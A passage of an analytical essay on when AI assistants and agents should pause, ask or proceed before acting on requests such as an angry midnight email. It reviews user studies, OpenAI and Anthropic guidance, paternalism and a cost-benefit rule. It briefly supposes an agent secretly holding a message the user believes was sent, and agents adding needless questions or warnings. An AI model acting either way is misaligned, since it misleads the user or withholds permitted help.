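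The median prompt was 15 words long with the normal button, 35 with the wait and 49 with the slider. Ratings of ownership, on a scale from 0 to 100, were about 28, 41 and 48 respectively. But after first trying to submit a short prompt, 15 of the 29 people held the button down until the time was up instead of writing more.

In a second experiment with 30 other people, the chatbot also suggested questions about the story whenever the writer stopped typing. Median prompt length rose to about 150 words with both the wait and the slider. The penalty disappeared at that length, so many people may have been writing to fill the gauge. The suggestions didn't significantly increase ownership beyond the level in the first experiment, although 24 of the 30 people welcomed them. Everyone used the normal button first, so practice may explain part of the difference in both experiments.

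Stronger ownership would have both a benefit and a drawback for Ruth. Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted later complained that the words weren't theirs, and writing more themselves might have prevented that. But if her agent had made Ruth write 150 words before it would help, she would probably have written a longer accusation and felt more attached to it. People value a mug more once they own it, and they may be just as reluctant to delete an email they worked hard on. Ruth could therefore feel at midnight that the email is hers and still not endorse it the next morning.

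### Time against engagement

People don't always use a delay to think, so Su and colleagues studied whether an assistant should respond to the thinking itself. They had 398 people write an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and another had a chatbot that would write text for them from the beginning.

The remaining two groups started with a chatbot in a teaching mode that offered guidance. People in the engagement group got a second mode, which would write text for them, once a language model had checked that their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. Each person in the timed group got the writing mode after the same number of minutes as a counterpart in the engagement group, even if their own page was blank.

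The writing mode became available to 60 people in the timed group before they submitted their essays. By then, only 22 of them had written a position and an argument, and 16 had written nothing.

Even so, the engagement and timed groups were alike in most ways. Both spent about 28 minutes on the essay, compared with 23 minutes for people who had immediate access to the writing mode. Text copied from the chatbot made up about a quarter of the essay in both groups, compared with 47% in the immediate-access group. The engagement and timed groups reported similar effort. The engagement group felt no more ownership, control or satisfaction than either of the other groups.

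The groups differed more in how they used the chatbot and in what they did afterwards. People in the engagement group sent 7.7 prompts on average, compared with 5.4 in the timed group and 3.4 in the immediate-access group. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources without AI help. Four of the passages contained a mistake. The engagement group finished in 17.4 minutes, the timed group in 20.3 and the immediate-access group in 22.2.

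They were faster but not significantly more accurate. All the groups judged between 62% and 66% of the passages correctly. When people in the engagement group spotted a mistake, they identified its type 90% of the time, compared with 84% in the timed group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), though Su and colleagues present it as an advantage in their introduction. Across all the flawed passages, including those where people missed the mistake, both groups correctly identified the type of mistake about 44% of the time.

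The comparison has other weaknesses. Su and colleagues recruited the timed group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and because of a software fault, 14 of its 94 members never got the writing mode they were due. The progress indicator also worked differently in the two groups. For the engagement group, it moved when they added to their argument, but for the timed group, it replayed someone else's progress regardless of what they wrote. People in the engagement group may have sent more prompts because the indicator rewarded their work.

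The timed group had an essay to write, sources to read and a chatbot to discuss them with while they waited. Their results therefore fit the counting experiments by Imas and colleagues, in which an hour's wait helped people who already knew their options. When people have something specific to think about, waiting seems to achieve much of what an engagement test does. The only evidence that the test adds anything more is the extra prompts and the three minutes saved.

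With an engagement test, people who have already done their thinking don't have to wait, but the test can't distinguish a calm argument from an angry one. Ruth's email would have passed at once because it states a position, that her manager takes credit for her work, and offers a year of examples.

### Questions and spoken assumptions

An assistant can also slow a conversation down by talking. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of positive friction to conversations with an assistant. The assistant can, for example, ask questions, repeat itself, give more detail than necessary, or state its assumptions, as in "I assume you mean the center of town." It can also pause, but the pauses the paper lists are mostly phrases such as "let me think", which give the user little silence to think in.

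İnan and colleagues report that these moves help a system work out people's goals and complete more tasks. Their evidence comes from human-labelled dialogues and simulated interactions, in tasks such as booking a hotel or directing a robot around a kitchen. A simulated customer doesn't lose patience or decide partway through not to travel. The categories were also hard to apply. When trained students labelled the same dialogues, the highest agreement between any two of them was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

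Still, hearing her agent's assumption might have helped Ruth more than any of the seconds-long waits. If the agent had said, "I'm assuming it was his decision to move the project," she might have realized that she didn't know whether it was.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a longer conversation to find out what people value. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, they had 21 people watch a computer-controlled farmer pick apples among its neighbours and say whether it behaved respectfully. A language model then guessed what each person had based their judgement on, suggested other things they might consider, and asked whether these mattered. Seven people revised their definition of respectful behaviour enough to go through the examples again. The conversation took 16 minutes on average.

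Afterwards, everyone labelled 50 more examples. A model that had read the whole conversation predicted people's labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a model that had seen only examples and explanations. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and the accuracies were 65% and 53%. But in that study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own answers reached 79%, so asking for more answers worked better than discussing a few of them.

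The improvement may have come from the conversation helping people express what they already cared about, or from the language model suggesting a definition that people adopted and the model then predicted successfully. Several participants said the suggestions had changed their idea of respect. People labelled the examples after the conversation, so if the conversation had changed anyone's mind, a model that had read it had an advantage. Kanwal and Tran's worry about assistants that shape the preferences they are judged by applies here on a small scale.

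### Putting up with it

How irritating people found a friction depended heavily on what they had to do. In Chen and Gero's writing trial, Think Multiplier raised frustration about three times as much as User Echo. One participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Another thought the only purpose of Timer Lockout was to frustrate people. By contrast, Su and colleagues found no significant difference in frustration or in how much the chatbot disrupted people's writing. Their participants had a helpful chatbot throughout, and only how readily it wrote for them changed.

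People also found ways around the frictions. One participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters to reach the 20 words that Think Multiplier required, although the program was supposed to reject repetition. Another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. Both could then use the chatbot as usual, with some pointless extra typing. An agent that required a reason before sending Ruth's email would probably receive many meaningless ones.

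The trials can't show how many people would leave an assistant because of friction. All 24 participants in the trial of six frictions finished the study, but they were promised a $30 gift card. Su and colleagues report on people who completed the session, and they blocked copying to and from other windows so that participants couldn't easily use another chatbot. Outside a trial, an annoyed user can switch to a faster assistant in seconds, in which case the friction gives them no extra time.

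Frictions that people choose to turn on avoid some of this. Chen and Gero point to ChatGPT's study mode, introduced in 2025, which works through problems step by step and can be switched off by the user. People who use it have decided in advance that they want to do the work, while most people who dictate an angry email haven't.

The trials with human participants also defined success in different ways.

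| Trial | Accuracy | Involvement | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Of people's decisions | How difficult people found the task | Not measured |
| Tan and colleagues | Not measured | Prompts and copying | Not measured |
| Chen and Gero | Not measured | Prompts, effort and memory of the text | Measured |
| Joshi and Vogel | Not measured | Prompt length and effort | Measured |
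| Su and colleagues | Of people's judgements about passages | Prompts, writing time and copied text | Measured |
| Blair and colleagues | Of a model's predictions about people | What people said in interviews | Not measured |

None of these researchers asked people a day or a week later whether they were glad of the friction or still stood by what they had written. The trials show that friction can make people work harder and, in some tasks, rely less on an AI's mistakes, but they don't show that it brings anyone closer to a considered preference, which premise 2 depends on.

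### Help before someone knows what they want

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have misunderstood the problem. They call it the Fantasia problem, after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his cleaning and falls asleep while it floods the room. In their account, people often approach an assistant with only a vague idea of what they want and normally work out the rest as they go, but the assistant treats the request as complete and makes the remaining decisions for them.

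Suppose that the next day Ruth asks for a letter to the personnel department about what happened. She hasn't decided whether she wants an apology, a transfer or just a record of events. The assistant writes a formal grievance. Jo and colleagues would call this premature execution, because the assistant acted before she had formed an intention. If the finished letter relieves her but harms what she wants in the long run, they would call it false satisfaction. If she spends the next hour improving the grievance without considering a transfer, the first draft has anchored her thinking.

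More clarifying questions wouldn't necessarily solve this. Jo and colleagues object that the usual training methods assume people know what they want but have left something out. An assistant trained this way might ask Ruth how formal the letter should be and when the project changed hands. Her answers would improve the grievance, but she would never consider whether she wanted to file one. The hotel bookings that İnan and colleagues used have the same limitation, since the customer's goal exists before the conversation starts. The objection doesn't apply to every question, though. Asking Ruth what she hopes will be different in a month could help her form a goal.

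Jo and colleagues propose that the assistant first work out what kind of task it faces and how far the person has got with it, then choose its help to match. Early on, it would set out different possibilities or ask about aims. Once Ruth had decided on a transfer, it could write the request. It would also tell her which stage it thought she had reached and let her go back. When it was unsure, it would weigh the expected harm of a wrong guess against the cost of asking, by minimizing

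E[M] + λC

where M is the harm from a response that doesn't fit, C is the cost of getting more information, such as the user's impatience, and λ (lambda) is how heavily the developer counts that cost.

For example, suppose a wrong letter would do 10 units of harm and the assistant has a 30% chance of writing one, so the expected harm is 3 units. If asking a question would cut that chance to 10% but add 1 unit of burden, with λ at 1, the total falls to 2 and the assistant should ask. For a shopping list where a mistake does only 1 unit of harm, with the other numbers unchanged, asking would raise the total from 0.3 to 1.1. The developer has to choose λ, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the right value may differ between users and that a poor choice can be paternalistic.

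The evidence for deliberate friction is thin. Jo and colleagues tested two systems trained for longer conversations, CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, on examples from writing, education and advice. CollabLLM often produced polished answers too early, while STaR-GATE's questions tended to be generic and to delay useful help. The tests were qualitative, so they illustrate these failures but don't show how common they are. The proposed assistant is a plan for research, and nobody has yet shown that people would be happier with it a week later.

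Jo and colleagues do propose to measure this. Their score for false satisfaction is

max(s_T − s_(T+Δ), 0)

where s_T is how satisfied a person is when the conversation ends and s_(T+Δ) is how satisfied they are some time later. If Ruth gives the agent 5 at midnight and 2 at breakfast, the score is 3. The browser extension BITE already collects pairs of ratings that could supply these numbers. But the formula counts falls and ignores rises, so ordinary inconsistency would look like harm. If half of all users raised their rating by a point the next day and half lowered it by a point, average satisfaction wouldn't change, yet the average score would be 0.5. As with the BITE ratings, researchers would need to compare short gaps with long ones to correct for this.

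Jo and colleagues' measure of premature execution fits Ruth's original email less well. It multiplies how firmly the assistant committed to an action by how unclear the user was and by how much the user had to revise afterwards. They suggest estimating clarity from signs such as how specific a request is and how much the user hedges. Ruth named the recipient, the accusation and the people to copy in, and she didn't hedge. She also had nothing to revise, because the email had already gone out. Either factor would bring the measure close to zero.

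At half past eleven, Ruth was clear that she wanted to send her email, but she had decided in anger and without knowing about the client. An assistant that waits for people to become clear about what they want would have sent it immediately. The Fantasia argument is much stronger for the vague letter to the personnel department, because she has no considered preference about it yet and a finished draft could take the place of one. Jo and colleagues add that acting too early is far more serious when an assistant sends emails or makes purchases, since the harm may be irreversible. They think this may call for rules on platforms and in public policy as well as better training.

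## When an assistant should pause, ask or proceed

Developers can't wait for better trials before deciding what an agent should do with a message like Ruth's, because their agents already send email and spend money. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both cover requests that a person might later regret.

### OpenAI's angry email

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the 29 October 2026 version of the company's Model Spec, argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. OpenAI organized the new version around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as making people better able to understand, choose and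 act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to Ruth's case. OpenAI wants the model to consider both what a user seems to want right away and how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more deliberately. One of its examples is a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. When appropriate, the model can raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as the user's actual choice.

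Under this rule, an agent may use a prediction to decide whether to speak up, but not to decide what happens to the email. If it expects Ruth to change her mind, it can tell her so, ask about the client or offer to hold the message until morning. It can't file the message away without telling her, and if she still wants to send it, the agent should do so. OpenAI doesn't want a model to follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval, which lets people down in situations they didn't foresee. It also doesn't want a model to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's own.

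The phrase "when appropriate" leaves open the hardest question, which is how likely or how serious regret must be before the model should raise it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, but it would be harder if Ruth's manager really had been taking credit for years and her objection was due by midnight.

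OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives more detail on what agents should do before they act. It says the agent and the user should share an understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, how much money and time it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, hotel, transfers and a $4,000 limit, and asks whether this is right. Agents should also prefer steps that are easy to reverse. In another example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it suggests archiving them instead.

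These precautions mainly guard against misunderstandings, but Ruth's agent understood her perfectly. However, in the 2025 version, OpenAI compared the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely when a request seems to be against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision.

### Anthropic's trusted friend

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that Claude should pay attention to when someone gives it a task. The first is Ruth's immediate desire, which is to send the email. The second is her final goal, which may be to get some acknowledgement of her work. The third is the standards she wouldn't think to mention, presumably including not being wrong in front of eleven colleagues. The fourth is her autonomy, meaning her right to decide matters within her own life, and the fifth is her long-term wellbeing. The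 document doesn't rank the five, so Claude has to balance them using judgement, which Anthropic relies on more than rules.

Askell and colleagues warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and they want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. They accept people's reliance on Claude if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case relying on Claude does them no harm, but it is different if they have said that they want to improve.

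That test concerns an idealized preference, since Claude has to predict what the person would endorse on reflection without waiting for them to reflect. The problems philosophers have raised about such predictions therefore apply to it. But the test governs how Claude should let a person depend on it over time, where a wrong guess is usually easy to correct. OpenAI's passage, by contrast, covers single acts such as sending an email.

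Askell and colleagues also treat too much caution as a fault. They don't want Claude to add needless warnings, condescend to people about their ability to make informed decisions, or check in more than necessary during simple tasks. But they also don't want it to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks. Ruth's email falls between these cases because she can't take it back, but the harm wouldn't be catastrophic.

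For such cases they suggest imagining two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about assistants that preach. The first might write about an agent that helped Ruth accuse her manager of something he hadn't done, and the second about one that lectured her at midnight on workplace communication. Neither would probably write about an agent that briefly asked whether she knew why the project had moved.

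Askell and colleagues want Claude to be open about deciding not to do all or part of a task. An agent that secretly held Ruth's email while letting her believe it had been sent would break this rule, and Ruth wouldn't know she could still reconsider.

### Published rules and actual behaviour

Neither document shows what a model does when someone dictates a furious message. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. The regretted messages that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude date from December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they don't test it.

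*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow its rules, but it was published seven months before the October version. To test the angry email passage, researchers could give an agent a hundred angry messages and a hundred calm but equally firm ones. They would record how often the agent raised a concern about each kind, whether its concern was specific, and whether it sent the message when the user insisted. An agent that questioned every firm message would follow the passage as badly as one that questioned none.

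### The charge of paternalism

Ruth is an adult, the email is about her own job, and she has said what she wants. On one view, that is reason enough to send it, and an agent that responds with doubts treats her as someone who can't be trusted to make that decision. The objection is stronger when one company makes the choice for millions of people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that chose one level of caution for everyone's private messages would face a similar complaint, because its users have different tempers, jobs and managers.

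Defenders of a pause can rightly reply that no design is neutral. An agent that drafts an accusation in ten seconds and puts a send button under it also influences what Ruth does. Somebody therefore has to choose a design, but that doesn't show that the slower one is better.

Colin Camerer and four co-authors proposed a more useful test, under the name asymmetric paternalism, in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). A measure passes if it greatly helps people who would otherwise make a mistake and does little or no harm to people who wouldn't. Holding outgoing email for ten minutes, with an undo button, would probably pass, since people who regretted a message at once could take it back and most others would hardly notice the delay. The twelve-day rule that infuriated American home buyers would fail the test.

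Small annoyances add up when many people bear them. Suppose people regret one message in a thousand, and each hold causes ten cents' worth of annoyance. A thousand holds then cause $100 worth of annoyance, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent more than $100 of harm from the one bad message. The test is also worded as if hasty and careful people were different groups, but Ruth can be careful on Sunday and hasty on Tuesday.

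The objection to slowing people down is weakest when they choose it themselves. Caswell (2026), in *This ChatGPT prompt stopped me from sending an angry message*, describes using a prompt designed to slow down emotional reactions during an argument, and counts it among her most useful. One writer's experience doesn't show that the prompt would help others, but she chose to use it and can stop whenever she likes.

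Being able to stop is also a weakness. Suppose Ruth tells her agent on Sunday to hold any late message to her manager, then at half past eleven on Tuesday tells it to send one now. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one from the same person, so the agent should send the email. Mowshowitz finds this order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version. He also reports that the model should use what it knows about a user without letting it override the details of a request.

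An agent that follows these rules can remind Ruth of what she said on Sunday, but it can't make her stick to it. If she wants to bind herself, she needs a setting in her mail program that the agent can't change, perhaps one that takes a day to switch off. Such a setting would also stop her from meeting a midnight deadline, so she might want an exception, such as letting a friend she has named release the message.

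Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested whether people think a day of reflection gives someone a better claim to decide without interference. Some participants in the experiment could limit how much risk another person took, and giving that person a day to deliberate didn't change the limits that others set. The result doesn't show whether deliberation improved anyone's decision, but it gives little reason to expect that waiting periods will replace stricter controls. An employer who distrusts what Ruth wants to send tonight may distrust it just as much tomorrow, even if she has spent the night thinking about it.

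### A rule of thumb

The arguments on both sides come down to how often a pause helps, how much it helps and what it costs. A simple rule puts them together. The assistant should pause when

p × L > C + D

where p is the chance that the person will change their mind during the pause, and L is the loss they avoid if they do. C is the cost of the pause itself, and D is the expected cost of wrongly deterring someone who would still have wanted to go ahead. The rule is only an illustration, and all the numbers below are invented.

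Suppose someone asks an agent late at night to buy a $900 exercise bike that the shop won't take back. There is a 20% chance that they will change their mind by morning and value the bike at only $500, in which case waiting saves them $400. Waiting also costs them $5 in inconvenience. There is a 4% chance that they would still want the bike but never order it, losing $150 of benefit, so D is 4% of $150, or $6.

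| Request | p | L | p × L | C | D | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 exercise bike, no returns | 20% | $400 | $80 | $5 | $6 | Pause |
| $20 phone case | 20% | $10 | $2 | $5 | $0.20 | Proceed |
| Urgent refill of an asthma inhaler | 1% | $20 | $0.20 | $200 | $40 | Proceed |

The phone case is just as likely to be a mistake, but the mistake is too small to justify making everyone come back the next day. For the inhaler, C is large because a night without it could be dangerous, and D is large because a patient who gives up on the order may go without it for longer. The agent can still check that the pharmacy has the right dose, since that doesn't make the patient wait or reconsider.

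An agent can only guess at p, but a rough guess is often enough. Pausing is worthwhile in the bike case if p is above about 3%, so the agent's estimate of 20% could be far too high and it would still be right to wait. In the phone case, p would have to exceed 52%. In the inhaler case, no value of p is high enough, because C and D together are twelve times L.

Being able to return the bike makes the decision closer. If the shop collects unwanted bikes and the buyer would certainly send this one back, a mistake costs perhaps $40 in trouble and fees. Then p × L is only $8, which is less than $11, so the agent should order at once. But people seldom use their rights to cancel. If this buyer had only a 50% chance of returning the bike, the average loss would be $220 and p × L would be $44, so the agent should pause.

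The formula Jo and colleagues propose for deciding when to ask a question also weighs harm against burden, but it has no separate term for people who give up on something they wanted. That term matters for Ruth because if she softens a justified complaint by breakfast and never raises it again, her change of mind is itself a loss and belongs in D, even though she agreed to it. The rule also covers only effects on the person making the request. An unfair accusation would harm Ruth's manager too, and preventing that harm isn't paternalism.

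### Matching the pause to the request

A less inconvenient way to let people change their minds may pass the test when a night's wait fails it. Suppose the agent waits ten minutes before ordering the phone case and lets the buyer cancel during that time. If this causes ten cents' worth of inconvenience and 5% of buyers cancel, the expected benefit is 50 cents, and almost everyone who still wants the case will get it.

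| Means | Stakes | Reversibility | Emotion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | High | Hard to undo | Strong, and likely to fade | The person may forget it or miss a deadline |
| Delayed sending with undo | Low or moderate | Impossible to undo after sending | Little, or a very brief burst | It goes ahead if the person is still angry or has stopped looking |
| One specific question | Moderate or high | Hard to undo | Mild enough for the person to take in the answer | It can steer the person |
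| Self-set waiting rule | Whatever the person chooses | Hard to undo | Strong and recurring | Few people will ask for one, and they may cancel it in the moment |
| Summary of consequences | High, with several effects to compare | Costly to undo | Calm | People may not read it, and the agent may predict badly |

A draft suits Ruth's email better than an undo button, because nothing goes out if she goes to bed angry. Ten minutes would be enough for her to notice that she had copied in the wrong person, but probably not to calm down. For most email the undo button is the better choice, because the writer usually wants to send the message and forgetting to send a draft would be the more common mistake.

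A question has to be about something that could change the user's decision. Asking "Are you sure?" only makes Ruth repeat herself, and a remark about her mood would probably annoy her. Asking "Do you know who decided to move the project?" draws her attention to a gap in what she knows. The agent should search her inbox first, in case the answer is already there. If she says she knows and still wants to send the email, further questions would look like an attempt to wear her down.

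Summaries of consequences are more useful for calm but complicated decisions, such as switching health insurance or signing a two-year phone contract. In these decisions, people struggle to picture what will happen later, as in the model of noisy foresight. An angry person, by contrast, may picture the consequences well and want them. A fair summary also has to include what happens if the person waits, or doing nothing will seem to have no downsides.

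Waiting rules that people set for themselves suit recurring situations, but few people will think to ask for one if, like most of the Humana employees, they don't notice that timing affects their choices. An agent could suggest a rule at a calm moment, perhaps a few days after Ruth tells it for the second time that she regrets a late message. She could then accept or refuse the rule while she has no email waiting.

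Sometimes the agent can act at once on the part of a request that is easy to reverse. It could reserve a refundable ticket, or put the bike in a basket that holds the price until the next day. If Ruth's objection really was due by midnight, the agent could offer to send a short factual objection to her manager alone and save the longer message to the team as a draft. She would meet the deadline and could still decide in the morning whether to send the longer message to eleven people.

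### Prompts that people stop reading

The rule of thumb treats each request separately, but every confirmation prompt affects how people respond to later ones. In 2025 OpenAI warned that an agent asking for several confirmations of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The warning is plausible, though OpenAI gave no figures. The trials of friction in AI assistants were too short to show how quickly people form this habit.

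False alarms are likely to make people ignore prompts, even if the agent is good at spotting trouble. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it handles 1,000 requests a month for one person, who would regret five of them. It flags four of the five, but also flags 5% of the other 995. The person gets about 54 prompts, and about 50 of them are pointless. After a few weeks, they may well approve the ones that matter without reading them, or turn off the prompts if the app allows it.

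One remedy is to settle more in advance. In OpenAI's London example, the user approves the whole trip and its budget once, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about every taxi. Another is to save prompts for actions that are consequential, hard to undo and unusual for that person. The assistant would check before sending Ruth's message to eleven colleagues at midnight if she normally writes to one person at a time during office hours. This would reduce false alarms, but the assistant would also miss some regrettable messages that looked routine.

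The form of the prompt also matters. People can approve a familiar box without reading it, but a question about the client is harder to answer by reflex because it changes with each message. Saving a draft depends less on attention, since the message stays unsent if the person ignores the prompt. But if a "send now" button always appears in the same place, people will probably learn to tap that without thinking too.

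### Who gains from haste

If an assistant pauses before a purchase and the buyer changes their mind, the seller loses a sale. Meta plans to take a percentage of sales made through Muse, so it would lose its share too. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbade its models to pursue revenue or extra sales for the company. In the Spec's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the assistant replies that the free plan may still serve them well.

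Such a rule limits the model's aims, but other people decide where the "buy" button goes and whether to judge a checkout by how many people complete it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says some of the Spec's public commitments cover OpenAI's intent in training its models and the limits on how it deploys them. Outsiders can't verify commitments about intent by testing a model's behavior.

Shops can also build their own agents on a developer's models. In another example in the 2025 Spec, a shop tells its agent to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and OpenAI treats this as a legitimate instruction. The new version may give shops more freedom to remove a pause. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has changed the principle about controlling side effects from a fixed rule into a default that users can explicitly override. In the 2025 version, developers could override such defaults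 too. If they still can, a shop could tell its agent to be less cautious about side effects, unless another rule prevents it.

Competition may not correct this, although OpenAI gave developers wide latitude in 2025 partly because it expected those who imposed overly restrictive rules to do worse in an open market. People may also abandon an assistant whose pauses help them, much as participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues disliked the most effective designs.

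When a customer wants to cancel, the same company gains from delay. It can add a waiting period, a list of lost benefits and two requests to confirm, and describe these as help with reflection. One check is whether it puts the same obstacles in front of people who want to buy. A difference might be justified if cancelling is harder to reverse, as when a patient gives up insurance that they couldn't get again. But someone who cancels a film subscription can usually rejoin within minutes, so L in the rule of thumb is small and there is little reason to slow them down.

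Speed can also help people act on second thoughts about a purchase. An agent that can fill in a checkout form can also fill in a cancellation form, book the courier and print the label, which removes much of the effort that leads buyers to put off returns. It could also ask someone who bought an exercise bike whether they still want it two days before the return period ends, when they have had time to find out whether they use it. An agent that earns a share of the sale has no commercial reason to send that reminder, so the buyer may have to ask for it when placing the order.
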